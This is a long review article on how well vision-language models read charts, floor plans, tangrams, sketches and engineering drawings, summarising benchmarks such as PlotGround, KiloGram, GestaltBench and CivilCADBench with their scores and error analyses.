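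Newer models read charts much better. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on every set of charts tested in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025). The best recent evidence is *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which has 1,119 questions about figures from biology preprints. The data behind the figures was also published, so the true value of every bar and point is known. Of 16 models, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 87.5% of its answers within 5% of the true value and 73.8% within 2%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.1% and 60.2%. All 16 models scored 11 to 24 percentage points lower at the 2% limit than at the 5% limit.

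When the models misread a value, they seem to report the nearest printed number or a round number close to it. One bar with a value of 4.99 ran visibly past 4, the last labelled mark on its axis, but eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4 and only three answered 5. Reading values this way causes larger errors on logarithmic axes, where a small distance on the page stands for a large difference in value. One model read 252.59 as 300.

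Real figures are probably harder than these scores suggest. Claude models built the test, and they dropped any item where their own reading of the figure was far from the data and favored large marks with space around them. A chart also has printed numbers that a model can use as a reference, which the house does not.

### Room areas and a pixel count

A very simple program is a useful baseline for some questions about proportion. Aliyev and Barsi (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-language Models for Zero-shot Room Area Estimation in Floor Plan Images*, took 100 floor plans and coloured each room by type, such as green for bedrooms and orange for bathrooms. They told the models what each colour meant, so the models only had to judge how much of the plan each colour covered. The prompt suggested imagining a ten-by-ten grid and counting the cells.

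The two models that gave usable answers, LLaVA-LLaMA 3 and MiniCPM-V 2.6, were off by 41% and 44% on average. A program that counted the pixels of each colour was off by 5.68%. These averages cover 472 comparisons, each for one type of room in one plan.

| Room type | LLaVA-LLaMA 3, mean error | MiniCPM-V 2.6, mean error | Pixel count, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 21% | 27% | 1.6% |
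| Bedroom | 42% | 22% | 1.5% |
| Bathroom | 26% | 39% | 11% |
| Kitchen | 57% | 67% | 3.8% |
| Balcony | 67% | 71% | 12% |

The models did worst on small rooms, partly because of the grid in the prompt. The average kitchen covers about nine of the hundred cells in an average plan, so miscounting by two cells makes an error of more than a fifth, while the same mistake hardly matters for a living room. But coarse counting can't explain all the errors on kitchens. MiniCPM-V 2.6 would have done better by giving the average kitchen area every time, and its estimates often got smaller as the real kitchens got larger. Both models also underestimated areas by about 3 square metres on average.

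LLaVA-LLaMA 3 and MiniCPM-V 2.6 are small open models, far behind the current ones, so we can't infer from the study how GPT-6 Astra would do. Counting pixels was also easy because each type of room had its own colour. Still, the result shows that the picture contained the information and that a few lines of code could extract it, so letting a model measure with code is an obvious remedy.

### Measured or remembered

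The door in the example is twice as high as it is wide, which is roughly the proportion of most real doors. A model could therefore get the correct answer, "two to one", either by measuring the drawing or by recognizing a door and giving the usual proportion.

This kind of recall works well for questions about physical size. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked models for the height, width or depth in centimetres of photographed objects that the researchers had measured with a tape. GPT-5.5, given only the text of the questions, came within 10% of the measured size on 36.9% of 331 questions. With the photographs, the best open models reached 30.8% and a person reached 39.3%. The researchers then cut out each object and enlarged it on the canvas by 1.4 times. Across all 12 open models, the typical answer did not change. When they replaced the object with a different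 one from the same scene, Qwen3-VL-235B lost about 20 points. So the strongest models did use the photographs, but mainly to identify the object.

Relying on an object's usual dimensions is sensible when estimating centimetres, since a mug does not grow when the camera moves closer. It is a mistake when judging proportions in a drawing, because the drawing alone determines them. To test whether a model is relying on memory or on the picture, researchers use pictures that contradict what is usual. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs each unusual picture with an ordinary one that differs only in the odd detail. If a model gets only the ordinary picture right, the benchmark attributes the error to expectation rather than a general inability to see. This inference is uncertain, because the model could also get the ordinary picture right from memory without seeing the detail in either. The wrong answers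 are more informative, since blind guesses would scatter and answers from memory would all match the usual value.

Most of this work has been on counting parts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs in images of birds and mammals with one extra leg, and got 2.12% right. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The majority answer of 25 human viewers was right for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time.

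Models gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed (about two thirds of the time) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). Calling the parrot "the animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the expectation of the usual number came from recognizing the picture, not from reading the name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognize, raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been altered. Reasoning before answering added 3.8 points in the four models tested. These gains are small against a gap of 42 points. Either the expectation is very hard to overcome or the models also see the parts poorly.

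Results on relative size are more encouraging. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on pictures edited so that, for example, a fly was larger than the strawberry next to it. When asked about the sizes in "this" picture, the models followed the picture 82% to 94% of the time, only 4 to 8 percentage points less often than with normal sizes. They more often made the opposite error, following the picture when the question was about the objects in general. When shown a giant fly and asked about flies and strawberries in general, Qwen2-VL answered correctly only 23% of the time.

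Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, did much the same with charts. One chart swapped the sizes of the circles for Mars and Jupiter, and the question was which planet has the larger diameter. Most of the 15 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tended to follow the charts, while a minority tended to give the real-world fact. Thirty people who answered the same questions overwhelmingly followed the charts. Instructions to rely on the chart, or on prior knowledge, worked well on some models and hardly at all on others.

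It is not clear why models follow the image when an object's size is unusual but miss an extra leg. One plausible reason is that a giant fly is obvious at a glance, while a fifth leg is a small detail that a model can overlook once it has recognized a dog. If so, judging the proportions of a drawing falls somewhere in between. Whether the door is taller than the window is easy to see, but whether the door is 2 or 1.7 times as high as it is wide depends on a few pixels, so a model's expectation of how doors usually look can influence its answer more.

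The tests with the fly pictures and the altered animals do not require a ratio, so they do not settle whether a model measures the door or relies on what doors usually look like. Redrawing the door as a square of 48 by 48 pixels would settle this. A model that measures should answer that the door is as high as it is wide and 15% of the wall's height, while one that relies on what doors look like will still give a ratio of two to one.

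## Asking what an abstract drawing depicts

Filling in the example house with solid black removes the door and the window and leaves a black square, which could be almost anything. With a black triangle on top, most people will see a house again. With the triangle attached to one side instead, the figure looks more like an arrow. The triangle looks like a roof only because of its position above the square.

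Bricks, glass or a doorknob can help to identify a house in a photograph. A sparse drawing has no such texture or detail, so the answer depends on the arrangement of the parts, which models tend to misread. Tangrams are an extreme case because people make every figure from the same seven flat pieces: two large triangles, a medium one, two small ones, a square and a parallelogram. Only the arrangement of the pieces can distinguish a dog from a boat. The task here is to say what a finished figure looks like, which is separate from placing the pieces to fill a given outline.

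### Recognizing an outline

Networks that label images have long had trouble with overall shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that these networks detect short stretches of edge and how those relate to each other, but not how they form a whole.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) compared neural networks with people, using pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. Five leading networks named the object matching the outline in 35% of trials and the one matching the texture in 27%. People got 87% right when asked to go by shape and 56% when asked to go by texture. Unlike the people, the networks were not told which cue to use. But even if both answers count as correct, the networks reached only 61%, so clearer instructions could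 not have closed the gap.

Another way to isolate arrangement is to keep the texture the same. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures that share local texture but depict different objects because the parts are arranged differently. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both, so it can't succeed by associating the texture with one object.

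In September 2026 the journal *iScience* published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Biyu J. He's team at New York University used pictures of common objects such as cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob. The team altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture independently to see which ones people and networks relied on. With only the overall shape available, every type of network did worse than people. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) reports that people reliably recognize a cat from a rough silhouette. The networks' labels for a cat included "crossword puzzle", according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026).

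Voss gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and offers two explanations that don't quite fit together. The first is that the weakness is structural and not a matter of data. The second, which Voss presents as the researchers' leading hypothesis, is that networks learn to rely on texture from large image collections because texture and label occur together so often. If the second is right, different training should help, and the tangram experiments suggest that it does.

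### One tangram and its parts

*Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes* (Ji, Kojima and colleagues, 2022) introduced KiloGram, a collection of 1,016 tangrams, most of them from a puzzle book. At least ten online workers described each figure. Each worker first completed the sentence "This shape, as a whole, looks like…", then selected one or more pieces and wrote what those looked like, continuing until every piece belonged to a part.

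Suppose a worker labels a whole figure "dog". The worker might then label the square and a small triangle as the head, the two large triangles as the body, the parallelogram as the tail and the remaining two triangles as the legs. KiloGram records which pieces each part label covers.

The label for the whole figure and the labels for its parts depend on each other. The parallelogram looks like a tail only to someone who sees a dog, and the figure looks like a dog partly because something tail-like sticks out opposite the head. Someone who sees a teapot might call the same parallelogram the spout. A model that answers "dog" and then points to the head as the tail has given a plausible label without correctly matching it to the parts that justify it.

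Ji and colleagues used the collection to test CLIP and ViLT, two models that match pictures with text. Given a description, the model had to choose the matching figure out of ten, so guessing would score 10%. All ten figures had the same number of parts, so counting parts did not help. In some versions the description also listed the parts, as in "dog with head, body, tail and legs", and in some versions each part of the figure had its own colour. The researchers tested both models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on about 6,600 examples of the same game with other figures. This table gives the percentage of correct choices.

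| What the model or person received | CLIP | CLIP, fine-tuned | ViLT | ViLT, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole label, black figures | 16.1 | 43.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
| Whole and part labels, black figures | 16.4 | 45.3 | 12.5 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Whole label, coloured parts | 15.9 | 40.8 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| Whole and part labels, coloured parts | 15.0 | 45.4 | 10.7 | 75.2 | 63.0 |

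Before fine-tuning, both models did little better than guessing when choosing the picture that fits a text, although CLIP was originally trained to do this. They could recognize a dog in a photograph but not one made of seven black pieces. Fine-tuning roughly tripled their scores on figures they had not seen, so the design of the networks was not the obstacle. The gain may not carry over to other abstract drawings, since the researchers trained and tested the models on tangrams.

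Part labels and colours together helped much more than either did alone, raising fine-tuned ViLT's score from 41% to 75% and people's from 48% to 63%. They hardly helped CLIP, which represents the whole picture as a single list of numbers and so has little chance of connecting the word "tail" with a particular coloured piece. ViLT, which processes text and picture together as current vision-language models do, kept improving as the researchers labelled and coloured more parts, up to about four.

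Fine-tuned ViLT beat the average person in the last row, but that average combines two groups of participants, one averaging about 53% and the other about 84%. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first group wasn't paying full attention to the part information. A perfect score was probably impossible, because the workers described each figure without knowing which others would appear next to it, and two of the ten could easily both look like a bird.

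### Unusual readings and wrong ones

People disagree a great deal about tangrams, and KiloGram makes it possible to measure how much. For each word in a description, Ji and colleagues calculated

w = (number of other people's descriptions of the figure without that word) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of descriptions of that figure. They averaged w over the words of each description and then over all the descriptions. If three people write "dog", "dog" and "wolf", the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the figure's divergence is about 0.67. A score of 0 would mean that everyone used the same words, and 1 that no two people shared a word.

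Disagreement averaged 0.91 over all 1,016 figures, and people agreed perfectly on only one. The measure overstates disagreement somewhat because it counts "dog" and "puppy" as completely different. People agreed more on how to divide a figure: on average, two workers grouped 5.3 of the seven pieces the same way.

So a model's answer isn't wrong just because nobody else gave it. This affects how to interpret the results of *SCENEGRAM* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025), which asked people and models to name 37 of the KiloGram figures. Each figure appeared in a grid with three photographs of one type of scene, such as a beach or a bathroom, or with three patches of plain colour. Ten people named the figure in each combination.

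The surroundings changed what people saw. Next to plain colours, four people called one figure a crab, two called it a bowl, and the others called it a dog, a seal, a letter C and a space ship. Next to bathroom photographs, five people called the same figure a sink. Next to beach photographs, seven called it a crab.

Junker and Zarrieß then gave the same pictures to four sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, and collected ten answers per picture from each model.

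| Model | Answers that used the model's most frequent label | Labels also given by the ten people who saw the same picture | Labels also given in KiloGram |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 58.5% | 26.6% | 35.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 36.7% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 59.2% | 27.6% | 50.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 79.5% | 26.0% | 54.5% |

Fewer than 30% of the models' labels matched one given by the ten people who saw the same picture, but ten people give only a small sample of the readings a figure allows. KiloGram has at least 50 descriptions of each of these figures, and more than half of the largest model's labels appear there. Only 34% to 40% of the labels from people in the new study do. Overlap therefore measures how common a reading is more than whether it is right.

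The first column shows how often the most frequent label was given, which was 37% to 79% of the time for the models but only 22% to 28% for people. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because the ten human answers came from ten different people, while the ten model answers came from one model with a setting that excluded its less likely words. Still, a designer who asks one such model for ten interpretations of a figure will get many repeats.

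Some of the answers were clearly mistakes. Next to mountain photographs, the models used the label "mountain" up to 74% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Junker and Zarrieß suspect that the models were describing the photographs instead of the tangram. Next to bathroom photographs, the largest model called the crab-or-sink figure a house in eight of ten answers, which might be defensible if the model could point out a roof and walls. The models are from 2024, and none are commercial.

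KiloGram's procedure is a fairer way to judge an unusual interpretation than counting how many people share it. The model has to assign pieces to each part, and the parts have to be in the right positions relative to each other. If the model labels the figure a house, the roof should be above the walls. If it assigns the roof to a piece at the bottom, or can't assign the pieces at all, the interpretation is wrong even if "house" appears among the human answers. Another check is to give a person the model's label and ten figures, as in the matching game, and see whether they pick the right one.

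### Seeing the whole in scattered cues

Some pictures have only one intended answer, which makes errors easier to count. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models on 2,813 pictures in which a person can make out a word, an animal or a face from scattered cues. The models averaged 18.7%, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the pictures. The models averaged 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals. The results depended heavily on the kind of picture.

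| What the picture shows | 11 models, lowest to highest | People |
|---|---|---|
| An animal in sparse black-and-white contours | 54% to 88% | 71% |
| An animal made up of typed symbols | 0% to 47% | 69% |
| An animal blended into a scene | 1% to 5% | 80% |
| A word blended into a scene | 1% to 8% | 83% |
| A known person in an abstract portrait | 0% to 8% | 57% |

The contour pictures are the closest to a tangram, and the models did well on them. Six models recognized more animals from the contours than from ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that the contours keep the animal's overall shape and remove the texture, which may make the shape easier to pick out. But contour fragments also preserve local details, so a model could recognize an ear or a hoof without putting together the whole outline. These scores therefore may not contradict the *iScience* result. In the symbol pictures,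 no single symbol looks like part of an animal, so a model has to use the whole arrangement. Four of the 11 models recognized none of the animals in these pictures.

Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o recognized 47.4% of the symbol animals, and GPT-5.5 recognized 0.9%. Averaged over all 12 kinds of picture, GPT-4o scored 21.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 15.6%.

Not all of the low scores mean that a model failed to see the hidden content. When a picture of cats contains a hidden phrase, a model that describes the cats is right about the picture but gets no credit. The researchers therefore gave three of the models the same 60 questions as two of the human participants, with the same hint about the kind of answer to look for. The gap remained, with the models scoring 18% to 30% and the people 67%. The portraits are less convincing evidence because they also require knowing who the person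 is, and some developers train their models not to identify people in pictures. The selection of pictures also favored people, because human reviewers removed those with unrecognizable content, including more than half of the contour and symbol animals.

GPT-6 Astra was not among those models, but *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it in the same month with 2,876 questions that people find easy. Each question qualified only if three people answered it correctly. The researchers then removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

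GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, with 65.6%. But Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if the model got it right in any of three tries, so a model with a one-in-three chance on each independent try would score about 70%. By the same measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on recognizing shapes and 68.9% on recognizing contours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.9% and 24.6%. The contour test had only 61 questions, but GPT-6 Astra solved 27 more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance.

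GPT-6 Astra still makes the kind of error that GestaltBench was designed to find. One picture hides a panda in zigzag stripes. GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once, and three other leading models also failed to identify the panda. Su and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on local cues, such as the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes, without combining them into an outline. The picture was made to show a panda and all three people who checked it agreed, so "cat" is an error rather than an unusual but valid reading. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

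Recognizing a rule that several figures share requires another kind of abstraction. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, April 2026) contains 800 multiple-choice questions in the style of intelligence tests. People averaged 80%, and every model averaged less than 50%. In one abstraction task, test-takers judge whether two patterns that look different have the same hierarchical structure. People scored 88%, while GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored between 20% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a composition task, which includes flat shapes that fold up into solids, people scored 82% and Gemini 2.5 scored 51.8%. Models did best on this task when the flat shape already looked like a cube.

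Sinha and colleagues also found that people's accuracy fell from over 80% on easy questions to 25% on hard ones, while the models' stayed between 20% and 45%. The researchers infer that the models lack the basic operations that the tasks require. Guessing would also produce flat scores, since a model that is already near chance on the easy questions can't fall much further. Advice on how to approach the question raised the scores on abstraction by only about 1.3 points. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so these results are only a baseline for newer ones.

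### Rough sketches and spoken comments

A hand-drawn sketch reveals more about what it depicts than a tangram does, because its lines can show an ear or a wheel directly. It reveals more still when someone spends longer drawing it. In *SEA*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed sketches of six kinds of object that people had drawn in 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. A classifier gave the correct label an average probability of 0.17 for the four-second sketches and 0.75 for the 32-second ones. The 32-second sketches typically included about twice as many of the object's characteristic parts.

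Park and colleagues also tested whether models can find those parts. Twelve volunteers drew 23,100 sketches of 300 kinds of object, spending 60 to 80 seconds on each. The models received a list of parts for each object, such as the head, ears and stripes of a zebra, and had to identify which ones were in the sketch. GPT-4o was right 85.5% of the time, and eight open models scored between 52.6% and 81.2%. The published error rates imply that about 64% of the listed parts were present, so a model that always answered "present" would score about the same, higher than two of the open models.

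GPT-4o's score is also probably higher than it would be on sketches in general, because it was tested only on sketches it could already recognize. The researchers had GPT-4o write a caption for each sketch, and if the caption did not name the object, they discarded the sketch and asked for a new one. Even on the sketches they kept, GPT-4o missed about 17% of the parts the volunteers had drawn, and about 6% of the parts it reported were not in the sketch.

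Designers' sketches present another difficulty because they leave much of the designer's meaning undrawn. A circle on the front of a toaster could be a dial, a light or an eye. For *When Drawing Is Not Enough* (Shi, Herremans and Choo, 2026), 11 people sketched ideas for toasters for half an hour while talking about them, which produced 58 sketches with transcripts. They then wrote down what they had intended. An image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, made two realistic pictures of each sketch, one from the sketch alone and one from the sketch and transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared both pictures with the written intention and rated each from 1 to 7.

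The median rating was 2 for the sketch alone and 7 for the sketch with speech, whether the pictures were rated on appearance, function or the experience of using the toaster. Speech very likely helped, but the size of the difference is less certain. A model from the same family as the generator rated the pictures, with no human raters. It saw both pictures at once, which tends to sharpen contrasts, and judged them against a written description, which favored a picture that drew on the designer's own words, whatever the sketch contributed.

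One participant wanted a toaster that spreads toppings automatically. From the sketch alone, the generator put the toppings in jars next to the toaster. When it also had the transcript of the participant's comments, it built compartments for the toppings into the body, which was closer to what the participant had in mind. The sketch showed the toppings, but did not show clearly enough how they were part of the toaster.

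Another participant wanted a toaster that looks like a monster. From the sketch alone, the generator produced an ordinary toaster with three windows on the front. With the transcript, it produced a monster with three lights, but the speech recognition had written "tree" where the participant said "three", and tree-like elements appeared around the toaster. In this case the speech was a better source than the drawing for what the parts were meant to be, but a worse one for how many there were.

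## Reading floor plans and engineering drawings

Unlike a tangram, a technical drawing should have only one interpretation, so architects and engineers draw objects as flat views from fixed directions, such as the front and above, using agreed symbols and line styles. A floor plan is one such view, showing a building from above as if it had been sliced horizontally.

To read a floor plan or engineering drawing, a model has to recognize the text and numbers, count the symbols, match each number to the edge it measures, match one view to another, and infer what the object is or how it fits with other objects. It can fail at any of these steps after getting the earlier ones right.

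### A steel plate in two views

Suppose a drawing shows a steel plate 80 mm wide, 50 mm deep and 20 mm thick. The top view is a rectangle with two circles of the same size, which represent drilled holes. The front view is a low rectangle with two pairs of dashed lines, which drafters use for edges hidden inside the material. The left pair runs from top to bottom, so the left hole goes all the way through. The right pair stops 8 mm below the top, so the right hole is 8 mm deep. The top view also gives two distances, 15 mm from the plate's left edge to the centre of the left hole and 40 mm from there to the centre of the right hole.

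| Step | Question | Correct answer | A wrong answer that fails only at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | What number stands next to the right hole's depth? | 8 | 3 |
| Counting symbols | How many holes are there? | 2 | 4, counting each hole once per view |
| Tying a number to an edge | How far is the right hole's centre from the left edge? | 55 mm | 40 mm |
| Relating views | How deep is the left hole? | 20 mm | 8 mm |
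| Inferring how the part works | Will a second plate with two matching 15 mm pins lie flat on this one? | No, the right pin is too long | Yes, the pins line up with the holes |

The last question alone would be a poor test of the other steps, because a model that misread the 8 as a 3 would still answer it correctly.

### Text and symbols

Models can now read text on drawings reliably. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier, on drawings of machine parts from textbooks, handbooks and design websites. Four of them, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 97.73% on text and tables, or 43 of 44 questions. The researchers kept many of the questions only if several strong models agreed on the answer. This removes the hardest cases, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on unselected questions.

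Symbols were much harder for models from the same period. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models on counting doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans. This table gives the percentage of plans on which each of four models got the exact number.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 34 | 89 | 82 |
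| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 27 | 91 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 16 | 91 | 76 |
| GLM-4.6V | 9 | 3 | 79 | 82 |

Bedrooms and toilets usually have a printed label, so a model can count them by reading. Similarly, a note saying "2 holes" on the plate drawing would let a model answer the counting question without finding the circles. Doors are usually drawn without a label, as a gap in the wall with an arc that shows which way the door swings.

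Exact counts are a strict measure. Gemini 3 Pro's door counts were off by 15% on average, which is typically one or two doors on a plan with ten. The counting rules also differed from everyday usage, with a double door counted as two doors, a sliding glass door as a window, and a row of adjoining windows as one window. The prompt explained these rules, but a model that found every opening and misapplied a rule would get the same score as one that missed an opening. The gap in accuracy between counting doors and counting bedrooms may therefore overstate the models' visual errors.

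### Which edge a number belongs to

The newest models are also good at matching numbers to what they measure, at least on clean prints. In November, *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on construction drawings of real bridges, tunnels and similar structures. Its 1,800 questions about single sheets each have six options, one to four of them correct, and a model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. A random guess would be right one time in 56.

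Each wrong option is the value a particular mistake would produce. One question asks for the vertical distances from the top of a bridge's pavement to the anchors on the side of its barrier. The correct options are 120, 350, 520 and 750 mm. Another option is 230 mm, the distance between the anchors at 120 and 350. A model that chooses it has probably read the drawing's numbers correctly but measured from the wrong place.

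| What the question requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a table | 95.7% | 87.2% | 75.4% |
| Choosing the right one of several similar parts | 94.2% | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Following a part from one view to another | 92.5% | 67.4% | 51.9% |
| Measuring from the right reference level | 94.5% | 71.9% | 48.1% |
| Using the right view or section | 87.8% | 76.9% | 57.1% |
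| Including the right set of parts | 87.0% | 62.8% | 52.1% |
| All single-sheet questions | 93.3% | 72.2% | 58.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20 points lower on following a part between views than on table lookups, while GPT-6 Astra scored only 3 points lower. Astra still has trouble deciding which view applies and which parts belong in a total. Both are related to the counting problem, which also requires deciding what to include.

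GPT-6 Astra did as well when the answer was spread over several sheets. It scored 95.3% when it received the relevant sheets with two similar-looking ones mixed in, and 94.5% when it had to find the relevant sheets in a set of about 30. One of these questions asks for the total weight of steel in three types of bridge segment. Each weight is on a different sheet, and the extra sheets have tables in the same format that should not be counted.

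The questions require the drawings. On a sample of 122, GPT-6 Astra got 95.9% right with the printed page and 11.5% right from the question text and answer options alone. But Zheng and colleagues made the prints directly from the designers' files, so the prints have no smudges, folds or handwritten corrections. Engineers repairing a bridge often have to work from scans of old record drawings, which are likely to be harder.

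### Large sheets

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) contains 377 questions about 107 complete drawing sheets from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport. The median architectural sheet is about 6,800 pixels long, so its small print becomes harder to read when a model shrinks the image.

The best of 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 52.65%, and GPT-5.5 scored 32.87%. The models wrote their answers instead of choosing from options, and an answer counted only if every essential part was right. GPT-6 Astra was not tested, but it would probably score higher, since it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 21 points on the single sheets in CivilCADBench.

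Li and colleagues sorted a sample of the errors by where the model went wrong.

| Where the error occurred | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Reading a number, symbol or other local detail | 12.1% |
| Attaching the detail to the wrong object | 17.2% |
| Working out how objects connect, or how views correspond | 47.3% |
| Combining the evidence into a final answer | 23.4% |

Another of their experiments suggests that poor perception plays a larger part than this suggests. When they gave four models the same sheets plus four overlapping crops of each, average accuracy rose from 36.38% to 49.34%. The crops showed only what was already on the full sheet, yet they removed about a fifth of the errors, more than the 12.1% in the reading category. Some errors that look like failures to relate objects probably began with detail the model couldn't see.

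Letting the models choose which regions to reread was less dependable. In one version, where a model could choose up to two regions, average accuracy rose to only 41.43%, and accuracy on the mechanical drawings fell from 44.12% to 36.47%, perhaps because a model that chooses the wrong region becomes more confident in the wrong evidence.

### From one view to another

Models from 2025 had trouble comparing views. In MechVQA, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on text but scored 58% on questions that require comparing views and 46% on questions about how the parts of a machine fit together. No general-purpose model scored above 62% on comparing views, although Qwen3-VL-Plus reached 74% on how parts fit together. Judging by the percentages, each kind probably had only 50 questions, so one answer changes a score by two percentage points.

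Kou and colleagues also trained the small Qwen3-VL-4B on about 80% of their questions. Its score rose from 22% to 84% on fitting parts together and from 20% to 64% on views. A small model can evidently learn a lot about how parts fit together from a few thousand drawings. But the test drawings came from the same kinds of source as the training drawings, so the gain may be smaller on a factory's own drawings.

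School geometry problems test the relation between views with less clutter. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand Space?*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (February 2026) collected 2,000 of them, such as matching a solid to its three views, supplying a missing view or folding a flat pattern into a solid. The best model, GPT-5, scored 58.5%, while people scored 96.3%. The paper sorts the models' errors into six categories.

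| Category | What the model did wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gap | Gave an incomplete or inconsistent chain of reasoning | 34.4% |
| Geometry violation | Broke a rule about how views line up or which edges are visible | 33.0% |
| Projection error | Misinterpreted a top, side or front view | 12.6% |
| Feature error | Left out a small component or invented an edge | 10.5% |
| Scale error | Did not preserve relative sizes | 7.2% |
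| Deduction failure | Did not combine several cues into a conclusion | 2.3% |

The shares add up to 100%, so each error apparently got one label, but Lu and colleagues do not say who or what assigned the labels. The categories also overlap. A model that gives the depth of the plate's left hole as 8 mm has misinterpreted the front view and also broken the rule that a hole must line up across views. The first two categories are also hard to separate, because the distinction depends on the model's written explanation, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. A safer conclusion is that geometry violations and projection errors, which both concern the views, together make up about 46% of the errors.

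Models from 2026 still did poorly when the task was only to match a drawing to a picture from another direction. In November, *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 pairs of images, each with a line drawing of a part's front and a shaded picture of a part, usually seen from a different side. The models had to say whether both images showed the same part, which was true for half the pairs. They scored between 52% and 67%, and guessing would give 50%.

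The averages don't show how strongly some models favor one answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected 95% of the pairs that did not match, but also 64% of those that did. Mistral Small 3.2 accepted only 9% of the matching pairs. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step first, it accepted 76% of the matching pairs but also 67% of the others, and its accuracy hardly changed.

Most of the models did worst when the picture showed the part from above or below. Claude Sonnet 5 recognized 98% of the matching pairs when the picture showed the part's right side and 46% when it showed the top. Some of the pairs may be impossible for anyone to judge with certainty, because two views at right angles share only one dimension. The front view of the plate, for example, shows its width and thickness, and the top view shows its width and depth.

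Most of the models also struggle when the drawing and the pictures show a part from the same direction. Given a drawing of a part's right side and four pictures of right sides, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the correct picture 69.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 63.7%. The other four models scored between 27% and 37%, and guessing would give 25%. The three wrong pictures were random parts, so many of the choices should have been easy. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so these results don't contradict its 92.5% on following a part between views in CivilCADBench. The CivilCADBench task also has printed labels and dimensions to help a model match the views, while the plain drawings in Blueprint2CAD have none. Adding a width and a height to each drawing did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the six models.

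### Recognizing the building or the part

A model can name the object in a drawing without having read the drawing carefully. While preparing MechVQA, Kou and colleagues had commercial models from 2025 describe each drawing, and experts then checked the descriptions. In the drawings they audited, the experts had to correct the number of views 41.6% of the time, but the kind of part, such as a shaft or a gear, only 1.0% of the time.

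Recognizing one particular building is harder, because the wrong options are buildings too. In *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) tested 25 models in September with 354 questions about photographs, floor plans, elevations (flat views of an outside wall) and sections (vertical slices). A typical question shows photographs of a house and asks which of four floor plans belongs to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 83.90%, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.23%, and the lowest score was 10.45%.

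People scored only 35.35%, but they were members of the public who were not required to have training in architecture, and they received two dollars for ten questions regardless of their score. Architects might do far better. Models may also have matched images by a shared drawing or photography style rather than by layout, because the images of each building came from one property listing or project page.

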